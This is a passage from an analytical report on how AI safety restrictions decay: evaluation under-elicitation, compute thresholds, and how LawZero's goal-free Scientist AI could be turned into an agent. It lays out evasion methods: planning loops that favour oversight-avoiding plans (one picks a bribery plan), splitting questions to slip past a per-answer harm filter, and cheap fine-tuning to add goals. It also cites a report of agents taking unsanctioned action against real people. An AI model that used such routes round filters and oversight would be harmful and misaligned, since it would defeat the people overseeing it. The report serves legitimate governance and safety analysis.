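| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
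| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much per doubling of the limit as FrontierMath scores did. The total gain on TerminalBench seems small because its limit rose by only about a third. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems, so it could easily be several points too high or too low.

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on every benchmark, including by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. These scores count a task as solved if any submission is correct, which is reasonable when the user can check the answers, as programmers often can by running tests. A user who can't tell which answer is correct gains much less.

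Newer models make better use of large token budgets. On AISI's short security tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. A test with a low limit may understate new models' abilities more than old ones', and make progress look slower than it is.

In earlier tests of the same kind, AISI found that each doubling of tokens added roughly the same amount to the success rate. If the price per token halves every year, a fixed budget buys twice as many tokens as the year before. At TerminalBench's rate, that would add nearly 3 points a year without any change to the weights or the scaffold.

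### Converting a gain into lost time

An improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of m shortens the time a threshold lasts by ln(m)/ln(g) years, where g is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. If progress is sixfold a year, a fivefold gain shortens it by ln(5)/ln(6), or about 0.9 years. A threshold with a twentyfold margin would then last 0.8 years instead of 1.7.

Most recent studies report gains in points, which an analyst has to convert into equivalent training compute. Suppose ten times the training compute adds 15 points on the command-line test. GPT-5.4's gain of 7.3 points would then be worth 10^(7.3/15), or about a threefold increase in compute, which equals 0.6 years of progress at a sixfold yearly rate. If ten times the compute adds 30 points, the same gain would equal 0.3 years of progress.

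A gain from scaffolding is easily counted twice, because estimates of algorithmic progress come largely from benchmark scores, which already include the effect of whatever scaffolds and budgets the testers used. An analyst should subtract only what an attacker could gain beyond those scaffolds and budgets. A one-off gain shortens the margin once, while gains that recur every year should be included in g.

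### Allowing for gains after the test

Evaluators can leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level that worries them. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and was treated as having reached the danger level once it passed half the tasks. Even a 10% success rate gives a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts.

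But such a margin doesn't help if the model scores zero because it lacks a tool that somebody later supplies. Nobody knows how wide the margin should be, because there is little data on how much several improvements add when combined. The measurement can also be too rough. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so the measurement error could be larger than a twofold margin.

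When METR assessed GPT-5, it also allowed for later gains, concluding that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to create the risks it was assessing. That conclusion applied only to small improvements, so it couldn't cover a jump like the one Mythos Preview made in hacking.

A second approach is strong elicitation, which means trying hard to get the best performance out of a model. Evaluators use good scaffolds, large budgets and sometimes fine-tuning. They also look for faults in their own setup. For example, METR read the transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex did unexpectedly badly, and found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces.

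Evaluators have limited time to tune scaffolds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning them for two models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the other models. Once a model is public, thousands of programmers can spend years improving scaffolds for it.

Large token budgets are also expensive. If each doubling of tokens adds 3 points, gaining another 20 points takes about a hundred times as many tokens. AISI is trying to predict large-budget results from runs with smaller budgets, and to find the budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. Extrapolation could mislead in either direction, since SWE-Bench Pro scores leveled off while TerminalBench scores were still rising at the highest token limit.

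Strong elicitation can itself be dangerous, because testers may remove safeguards to see what a model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Scheduled retests can pick up improvements that nobody foresaw, but only if evaluators also update their methods. Rerunning an old test with an old scaffold would mostly reproduce the old score. Epoch AI, for example, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its SWE-bench scaffold in February 2026. Evaluators may also fall behind. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity can delay measurements or force it to skip a model.

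A fixed retesting schedule leaves a gap between an improvement and the next test. If someone publishes a much better scaffold a week after a yearly retest, people can use it for almost a year before evaluators measure its effect. Evaluators could shorten the gap by also retesting when a major new scaffold comes out or token prices fall sharply.

A developer can respond to a worrying retest of a closed model by tightening access or lowering token limits, but a retest of an open-weight model is useful only for warning defenders.

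## Judging whether a goal-free predictor can be turned into an agent

A programmer can use a scaffold to make a model more capable or to give it a goal it never had. The second use is a problem for proposals to make AI safe by leaving goals out. The most developed of these is the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is building.

A goal-free predictor could become an agent by accident, if training produced goals that nobody intended, or on purpose, if somebody added a goal to a predictor that works as designed. LawZero's researchers have a formal argument that accidental conversion is unlikely. They don't claim to have ruled out deliberate conversion, which may take only a short program.

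### The Scientist AI

Fornasiere and colleagues want an AI system that predicts without favouring any outcome, as the laws of physics do when used to predict where an apple will land. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator gives the probability that each statement is true. Only the estimator has to be neutral. A misleading argument from the generator does little harm as long as the estimator evaluates it neutrally.

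Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the estimator a Predictor and write its output as Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true in context x. Training pushes Q towards

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is a fixed dataset of n observations and P_0 is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours simple explanations. P_n is called the Bayesian posterior, and it gives the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. A predictor counts as honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, and never on what the answers would bring about. An honest predictor can still be wrong.

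LawZero is still testing the components at increasing scales. The 2026 paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it.

### Keeping goals out of training

Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote for a purpose. A model that learns to continue a salesman's letters learns to push for a sale. With enough human text, a model may also learn to imitate deeper drives, such as self-preservation.

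LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is either an established fact or a report that someone said something. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. "You must buy this today" becomes "the salesman wrote to a customer in March that she must buy it that day", which is true even if the offer is a bad one. The predictor can explain the new sentence by understanding salesmen, without having the goal of making a sale.

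Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claims, while a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people who make them. Training also requires the predictor to estimate whether each claim is true, so that it learns about the world as well as about what people say. This works only if the predictor keeps "x is true" separate from "people say x", even on subjects where nearly all its data is about what people say. Bengio and colleagues treat this separation as an assumption that experiments will have to test.

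The other safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning aimed at real-world outcomes. It also rules out choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, because a version might score well by making the world easier to predict.

An example in the 2026 paper shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The chance of a step to the right is whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any probability it announces in this range is therefore correct, so a predictor that had the goal of keeping the marker at +5 could steer it there, without ever making a bad prediction, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

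Consequence invariance blocks this by requiring symmetry. Left and right are equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a step right from +3 must equal the probability of a step left from −3. A predictor steering towards +5 would break this rule by giving a step right a probability of 3/4 from both positions. One steering towards 0 would satisfy it, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and require symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces.

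### How unlikely an accident is

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so it could produce a predictor with a goal by chance, even if it never rewards one. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability of getting a dangerous predictor.

They begin with a specific harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind a safety filter raises the log-odds of that harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with never answering at all. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to how far their answers are from the posterior. Their main theorem is

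probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that both numbers are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

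They offer this only as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on assuming that the mistakes are independent. A predictor with a wrong model of how people become dependent on chatbots might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, in which case the share of dangerous predictors could be close to 1%.

The argument about C_bad is that nothing in the training points towards harm, so dangerous predictors could become more common only by coincidence. That seems plausible, but nobody can calculate either number for a real system. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would be only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

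The safety case also assumes that nobody chose the data to steer the predictor, and that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the filter. Anyone who doubts that C_bad is small can fall back on a simpler result. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior is. This result offers less reassurance about the imperfect predictors people would actually use.

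### What LawZero says about deliberate conversion

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues covers neither the misuse of an honest predictor nor the safety of agents built on top of one. Its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

Where a task needs agency, Bengio and colleagues would put it in a separate program that people can inspect, and have the predictor check each action the program proposes. In their 2025 proposal, they suggested that people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. They thought a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its safety filters in place, would be a good starting point.

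A Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, but this does little to prevent the question-and-feedback loop that the 2025 proposal describes. Ordinary language models also lack this memory, and programmers routinely build agents from them.

### A planning loop with 1,000 questions

Suppose a company wants a permit for a new factory. It has to choose a site, a design and a way of dealing with objections, and it has ten options for each. A short program could do the planning:

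1. List every combination of the three choices, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 plans.
2. For each plan, ask the predictor how likely the company is to get the permit if it follows that plan.
3. Select the plan with the highest probability.
4. Carry it out, or send it to someone who will.

Asking 1,000 questions at one cent each costs $10. Suppose the best legal plan has a 62% chance of success and a plan that includes bribing an inspector has an 81% chance. The program selects the plan with the bribe. The predictor gave its actual estimate each time, and it would have given the same answers to a detective investigating corruption.

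The goal is entirely in step 3. If the programmer changes "highest" to "lowest", the same predictor helps to block the factory.

The program can also react to events. After the company chooses a site and sees the response, the program adds this information to the question and compares the 100 remaining plans, then the last 10. This takes 1,110 questions in total. The combined system now pursues a goal and adjusts to what happens.

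Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking a predictor for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even without a reward. Almost any plan is more likely to succeed if nobody can interrupt it, so a loop that compares enough plans will tend to select those that avoid oversight, even if nobody asked for that.

### Scaling up the loop

Checking three choices is easy, but ten options at each of 20 steps make 10^20 plans, and asking the predictor about every plan would take about 3 million years at a million questions a second. A programmer would search more selectively, for example by keeping only the five most promising partial plans after each step. That takes 10 questions for the first step and 50 for each of the other 19, or 960 in all.

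This shortcut requires a predictor that can judge an unfinished plan, which a Scientist AI should do well. Real problems also don't come with ten labelled options, so the system's own generator or an ordinary language model would have to generate them. The system would miss any good plan that neither one generates.

Prediction errors are a subtler obstacle, because picking the plan with the highest estimate favors plans whose chances were overestimated. Suppose all 1,000 plans really have a 10% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates follow a bell curve with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The top plan's estimate will be about 26%. If the plans' real chances also vary, typically by 5 points around 10%, the top plan's estimate will be about 33% and its real chance about 21%. The loop overestimates this plan's chance of success, but the plan is still about twice as likely to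 succeed as the average one.

Larger errors in unfamiliar situations could do more damage, because a wide search will find any strange plan that the predictor badly overrates. This may be the best technical reason to expect crude loops to fail on hard problems. But a predictor that matched the exact posterior would already have allowed for errors that happen to favor a plan. LawZero's system would therefore make a better planner as it got closer to matching that posterior, which is LawZero's own target.

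At one second per answer, a predictor would take 17 minutes to answer 1,000 questions one at a time. That is too slow for fighting off a defender on a computer network but fast enough for planning a crime over several months. Someone with enough hardware could run many copies at once. The Scientist AI's more careful mode, which averages over several sampled explanations, would be slower.

Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent without the search. Bengio and colleagues argue that a well-trained Scientist AI would keep the information needed for ordinary next-word prediction, and that someone could recover it with suitably worded questions. A person with the model could ask what a skilled criminal would write next in a plan, choose a word according to the probabilities, and repeat. Choosing among 100,000 possible tokens takes about 17 questions if each one halves the list, so a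 1,000-token plan would take about 17,000. The result would work like an ordinary language model imitating a person with a goal, and existing scaffolds could run it.

### Adding goals through training

Someone with the weights can also directly train the predictor to pursue goals. No one has published an attempt to do this with a Scientist AI, so the nearest evidence comes from language models.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only been through pretraining. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked which were right. Each answer then received a score

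A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. DeepSeek also rewarded a required layout, but gave the model no examples of how to reason.

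The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. It used around 208,000 different questions, each about 1.6 times, and 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek reported roughly 101,000 hours of chip time, which costs about $200,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than 4% of the chip time used to train the underlying model.

Copying a model that already reasons is far cheaper. For *s1* (2025), researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 examples selected from 59,000. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that this took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and cost a few tens of dollars. *m1* (2025) used the same method for medical questions. Training a model with 7 billion weights took minutes on eight H100s, even with 23,000 examples,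 and training one with 32 billion took a few hours on sixteen.

The low cost fits the idea that a model learns nearly all its abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly changes how it uses them. But cheap copying has limits. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that *s1*'s accuracy appeared to rise with longer reasoning, as it does in OpenAI's o1, mostly because cutting the reasoning short lowered the score. Models trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, can exceed their earlier best by reasoning for longer.

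These systems answer questions but don't act on the world. DeepSWE, a coding agent that the Agentica project and the company Together AI released in July 2025, is a useful example of a system that does. They applied reinforcement learning to another Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, using about 4,500 software tasks and 64 H100s for six days. That took about 9,200 chip-hours, or $18,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The agent solved 42% of the tasks on the SWE-bench test, up from about 23%. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions and reason, so the $18,000 covers only the last part of the conversion from predictor to agent.

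These costs probably wouldn't carry over exactly to a Scientist AI trained from scratch, which would output probabilities rather than text and have no habit of writing as if it were a person with aims. An attacker would first have to build something that turns its probabilities into actions, or start from the generator, which already produces statements. But the predictor would know a great deal about how agents reach their goals, because it has to predict what people do. Redirecting that knowledge should take much less training than creating it.

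A sensible guess is that converting a full Scientist AI into an agent would cost between DeepSWE's $18,000 and R1-Zero's $200,000, or more if the model is very large. LawZero's short-term version should be cheaper to convert, because the 2025 proposal would make it by fine-tuning an existing language model. The results from *s1* and DeepSWE apply to it almost directly.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their formal argument no longer applies if the predictor is trained on the results of its own actions, and that such training brings back the pressure to develop goals.

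### Whether tools stay tools

The debate about goal-free AI began long before today's language models. In "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an AI safety organisation for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both start by working out which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action.

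Karnofsky thought programmers could simply choose the display version. But the separation that allows this choice also makes conversion into an agent easy, since a programmer who can replace "carry out" with "display" can also change it back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the organisation, replied the same year that a driver can check a route at a glance, but a plan from a system far more intelligent than its user might have too many steps and side effects for anyone to check. The system would have to decide which consequences to show, and it could do that well only if it understood what people care about. Building a system that understands this is a large part of the problem that tool AI was supposed to avoid.

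The Scientist AI only partly addresses this. A user can ask it for the probability of any particular harm and keep asking for the reasons behind an answer. But the user still has to think of the harms to ask about, or find someone who can write a general description of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing such a description, with no loopholes that a determined search could find, would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values.

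Gwern Branwen made a different objection in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He argued that people are slow, so a company that lets its system act will beat one that waits for a person to approve each step. He also argued that systems that choose their own data, experiments and calculations learn better, so agents should become more intelligent as well as faster.

Developments since then mostly support Branwen. The leading companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and sell agents that act with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues reply that the program around a predictor can search, run code and consult databases, while the predictor only takes in the results. This addresses part of the argument about learning, though nobody has shown that such a system can perform as well as agents.

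The 2025 proposal does little to address the speed advantage of agents. It describes a research cycle in which the AI suggests the most informative experiments and people carry them out or simulate them. If a scientist needs ten minutes to review each suggestion, an eight-hour day allows 48 experiments. A rival could run far more by connecting the suggestions to a robotic laboratory, which would turn the predictor into an agent. Competition therefore gives people a reason to convert a predictor even if they mean no harm.

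### The chess-move objection

Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of the 2025 proposal on an online forum, where a commenter objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The commenter said it would be easy to train a classifier, which the proposal treats as having no goal, to sort chess moves by quality. They argued that this classifier would become a chess player, with no change to the model, once people started calling its outputs moves.

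This argument is right about the whole system but less convincing about the model. If someone always plays the classifier's lowest-rated move, the system will lose quickly, but the ratings won't change. A capable agent with the goal of winning might notice this and give false ratings. The classifier has no such goal, so its user can choose the goal or stop.

Another commenter similarly argued that an agent's outputs are dangerous because the agent chooses them to bring about a result even if people try to prevent it. A predictor's outputs instead depend on what is true, whatever its users plan to do with them. The commenter thought that training a system for years on a company's share price would almost certainly produce an agent, that today's reinforcement learning is much less likely to, and that training on the accuracy of each answer is the least likely to.

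The objector agreed that these differences help, but doubted that people could easily choose not to build an agent. Someone who always does what the predictor recommends may have created an agent without meaning to. A third commenter gave the example of asking a predictor what code to put into a robot and then installing it. No loop is visible, but the code could pursue a goal for as long as the robot runs.

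The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The Scientist AI might prevent hidden agents, which can work against everyone, including their owners, even if it's easy to build agents from it. The commenter who defended predictors accepted that a predictor run in a loop with feedback could in principle become as dangerous as a system trained over long periods to achieve outcomes. That commenter thought asking a predictor for a single plan was much less worrying, but another commenter was less sure.

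### Guarding the questions

If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can build a loop only from the questions they are allowed to ask. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a safe public service would need just two rules. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. A second copy of the system would estimate the harm each answer might cause and block the dangerous ones.

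The ban on questions about agents would stop the factory loop, because a permit depends on what officials do. It would also stop someone from asking what a criminal would write next. It is weaker against technical plans, since a question about whether a reaction yields more product at 80 degrees mentions no agent. A loop could work through a thousand such questions, each resembling ordinary chemistry.

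The harm filter has to catch those, but it can miss the combined effect of many answers if it judges them one at a time. In the 2026 paper, the filter withholds an answer if it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, the harm starts with a one-in-a-million chance, and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.0099. Every answer gets through, and if the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 9.9. That multiplies the odds by about 20,000 and raises the chance of harm to about one in fifty.

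Bengio and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up, and suggest a risk budget for a whole series of answers. With a total budget of 1, this loop would get 101 answers, a tenth of what it needs. A determined user could put the remaining questions to another company's model, or open ten accounts, which the developer would have to link and search for patterns. Honest chemists who ask many questions would sometimes run out of budget too.

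Screening can still make it much harder to turn a predictor into an agent. It works best against plans that need thousands of closely related questions and worst when a few answers are enough. The developer can also switch it off, by choice or because a government tells it to.

None of these safeguards work once the weights are released. Anyone who has the weights can delete the filter, ignore the budget and run the loop as often as their hardware allows.

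| Who has what | Could goals arise by accident? | What deliberate conversion takes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with the only copy | Unlikely, if the formal argument's assumptions hold | A decision by the developer |
| Outsider with screened questions | Unlikely, on the same assumptions | Splitting a plan into harmless-looking questions and evading the limits |
| Outsider with unscreened questions | Unlikely, on the same assumptions | A short program and the price of the questions |
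| Anyone with the weights | Unlikely until they train it on outcomes | The same program, or perhaps $18,000 to $200,000 of training |

If someone wants to build an agent, leaving goals out of the predictor adds very little protection beyond controlling its weights and the questions it is asked. The design is more valuable to a developer who doesn't want an agent. A company with a working Scientist AI would mainly have to guard against people, whereas a company with a powerful agent also has to guard against the agent. If LawZero published the weights, careful users would keep that advantage, but everyone else would have a well-informed planner that they could turn into an agent just by giving it a goal.

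## Comparing the three rates of decay and setting review dates

The table compares the three kinds of restriction, with separate rows for two safeguards that stay in a model's weights after release.

| Restriction | What fails | Shape of the decay | Measured rate | Cheapest way past | Can anyone reverse the loss? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A dangerous model needs less compute than the threshold | Gradual, with steps | Compute needed falls about tenfold a year (3 to 20) | A more efficient training run | Yes, by lowering the threshold | Moderate for the rate, low for the starting compute |
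| Access limit on a closed model | The weights of an equal model become public | Sudden | About 6 months (3 to 10) | A download and rented servers | No | Moderate for general ability, low for a single skill |
| Refusals in open weights | Someone trains them away | Over at release | None | Minutes or hours of fine-tuning | No | High |
| Knowledge left out of open weights | Someone trains it back in, or switches models | Unknown, then sudden once a restored copy is public | None | Another model without the gap | No | Low |
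| Goal-free design | Someone adds a goal | Over as soon as an outsider has the weights | None | A short program, or perhaps $18,000 to $200,000 of training | Only while the developer has the sole copy | High that it can happen, low for the cost |

Analysts can estimate expiry dates only for the compute threshold and the access limit, because only those two have measured rates of decay. Whether a loss is reversible may matter more than how fast it happens. A legislature that acts late can still lower the threshold to cover future models, but a developer can't recall published weights.

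### One model followed through time

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, and offers it only to customers it has screened. The model's hacking skills worry regulators. A run of that size is plausible, as Vladimir Nesov guesses in the backslashN thread that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $1.4 billion.

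The next table gives fast, middle and slow assumptions, and then the month in which each event happens. The scaffold's gain is added to any improvement already included in the rate of progress.

| | Fast decay | Middle | Slow decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumption:* yearly fall in training compute needed | 20-fold | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| *Assumption:* compute-equivalent gain from a better scaffold | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
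| Restricted launch | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Open-weight equal appears (assumed) | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| Better scaffold appears (assumed) | Month 4 | Month 7 | Month 12 |
| An equal model can be trained below 10^26 FLOP | Month 5 | Month 8 | Month 21 |
| A group with $1 million can train its own | Month 23 | Month 31 | Month 60 |

In the middle case, screening limits access to the capability for six months. Then an open-weight model matches it, and anyone who can rent the servers can use it. A month later, someone publishes a better scaffold. By then, better methods have cut the compute needed to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the scaffold halves that to 1.3 × 10^26. About six weeks later, the compute needed falls below California's threshold.

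The last row includes a 1.3-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware. A criminal group that wanted to train its own copy would have to wait 31 months, or longer if progress slows after two years, but it could have downloaded an equivalent model two years earlier.

Changing one assumption at a time in the middle column shows which matters most. The threshold fails in month 18 if the rate of progress is threefold and in month 7 if it is twentyfold, both still after the open-weight release. Without a better scaffold, the threshold lasts until month 12. A ten-month open-weight lag does change the order, as the threshold then fails before the access limit, but by less than two months.

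The compute used to train the original model matters far more. If the run took 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^27, the threshold fails on launch day in all three columns. A tenfold error is quite possible, since Sacks's figure for leading models was more than ten times the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. A regulator who could improve only one input should find out how much compute the leading models used.

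If the company's model were a goal-free predictor, an open-weight model of equal capability would probably be an ordinary language model that its developer had already trained to act as an agent. Someone who wanted an agent could download that model instead. The goal-free design would then stop protecting against deliberate misuse in the same month as the access limit did, even if the company never lost its own weights.

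### How one failure speeds another

Each of these events can bring the others forward, which the timeline does not account for. When a developer publishes weights, access limits on that model end and anyone can add a goal to it. Other developers can also collect unlimited answers from it for distillation, with no company watching for suspicious customers. This helps them train equally good models with less compute, so the compute threshold fails sooner.

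Algorithmic progress makes a release more likely because it lets more companies afford to train a model at the same level. Suppose each company that can do so has a 10% chance of publishing its weights within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is 41% with five such companies and 88% with twenty.

A better scaffold can make an access limit ineffective sooner, because a weaker open-weight model may then be able to do the damage the limit was meant to prevent. If progress is tenfold a year, a scaffold worth a twofold compute gain can shorten the limit's useful life by up to 3.6 months. Using more compute while a model runs has a similar effect. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that this extra compute is harder to monitor because it doesn't need the large, centralised data centres that big pretraining runs do. It also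 makes each use more expensive, which limits how many copies an attacker can run.

Agents may speed up algorithmic progress itself by doing research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by people and by AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, and doubling both inputs doubles the speed. METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to give them more compute.

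Restrictions can also make one another last longer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distill from and less advanced methods to steal. It would then take longer for an open-weight model to match a restricted one.

### Whether leaders still meet dangers first

Pilz and colleagues are fairly hopeful about falling training costs because they expect the richest developers to stay ahead. Better efficiency lets newcomers reach a given capability for less money (the access effect), but it also lets the richest developers get a more capable model for the same budget (the performance effect).

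Suppose a leader trains with a hundred times as much compute as a follower, and both progress tenfold a year. The follower reaches today's frontier in two years, but by then the leader is again a hundred times ahead. New dangers should therefore appear first at the few companies that spend the most. Governments can watch those companies closely, and the companies can use their models to build defences before weaker developers catch up.

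Hacking in 2026 was a good test of the order of events that Pilz and colleagues predicted, and events happened in that order. Mythos Preview came from a leading developer, and defenders had about four months with it before an open-weight model caught up. But four months is a short time to repair the world's software. A leader's head start can also be much shorter than the gap in training compute implies. Kimi K2.5 used perhaps a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, which implies a lag of two years, but it caught up in under seven months.

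Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions in which the leaders' advantage helps less. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. For example, computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra compute brought little benefit and smaller developers could catch up. In other fields, attack is much easier than defence. A leader's protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may then be a better defence than a more capable AI.

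Leaders may also miss a dangerous capability if they don't test for it thoroughly. And if they find that a model is uncontrollable and keep it switched off, they can't use it for defence. Meanwhile, better efficiency keeps bringing similar models within reach of less careful developers. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a voluntary pause among a few leading companies to become less effective the longer it lasts.

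Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs is compatible with the claim that big spenders reach new capabilities first. Some of the models that advanced the frontier were fairly cheap to train, but 机器之心 reports that the disclosed figure is for a single training run, which doesn't include the experiments that made the run so efficient. Anthropic is also still one of the world's largest users of AI computing. The disclosure does undermine the common shortcut of identifying big spenders by the size of their largest run.

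It also suggests that secret methods may hold smaller rivals back more than the price of compute does. Secrecy is a weaker barrier because methods can leak.

### Agreements that monitor large clusters

International agreements have the harder task of finding developers who are trying to hide. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040. The deal also makes all AI research public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, to a first approximation, everyone could see the training code and results that any AI researcher sees, and run the same experiments.

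Plan A allows this openness because governments would monitor the computers needed to use the methods. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its case that about 99% of the world's AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. On this view, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with declared projects.

backslashN's worry in December 2026 was that unmonitored computers might already be nearly powerful enough to train dangerous models. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. A covert developer willing to wait a year would need only 8,000. If the required compute falls sixfold a year, the same capability a year later needs about 1,300 chips running for a year.

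The same arithmetic determines how long a pause can safely last. Suppose all declared projects stop at some capability level, and a covert project has a hundredth of the compute then needed to reach it. If that requirement falls three- to sixfold a year, as suggested earlier for a worldwide cap, the covert project reaches the level after 2.6 to 4.2 years. If negotiators overestimated the starting requirement by a factor of four, it takes only 1.8 to 2.9 years. Another commenter in the thread also concludes that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that the pause therefore can't last as long.

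Plan A allows declared projects to keep advancing slowly, so a covert project would have to advance faster to catch up. This would help the declared projects stay ahead, but it wouldn't prevent someone from secretly reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

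Nesov answers the worry by suggesting that the worst capabilities may need well over 10^26 FLOP. Another reply is that public methods may help small projects less than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one improvement makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times more efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times more efficient. A covert project using 10^25 FLOP would still get most of the benefit, so this reply is more reassuring about amateurs than about states.

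A third reply is that research needs a lot of compute. Tadepalli thinks this favours rules that limit research compute, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects companies to have more difficulty running the experiments that lead to better algorithms if compute becomes harder to obtain. However, this reply is weaker under Plan A than under a secretive system, because a covert project could copy published results without repeating the experiments. Limits on research compute would still help by slowing the discoveries it could copy.

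Governments also lack the tools to check such an agreement today. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training now would probably require countries to shut down their data centres and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

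### Tracking all of a company's compute

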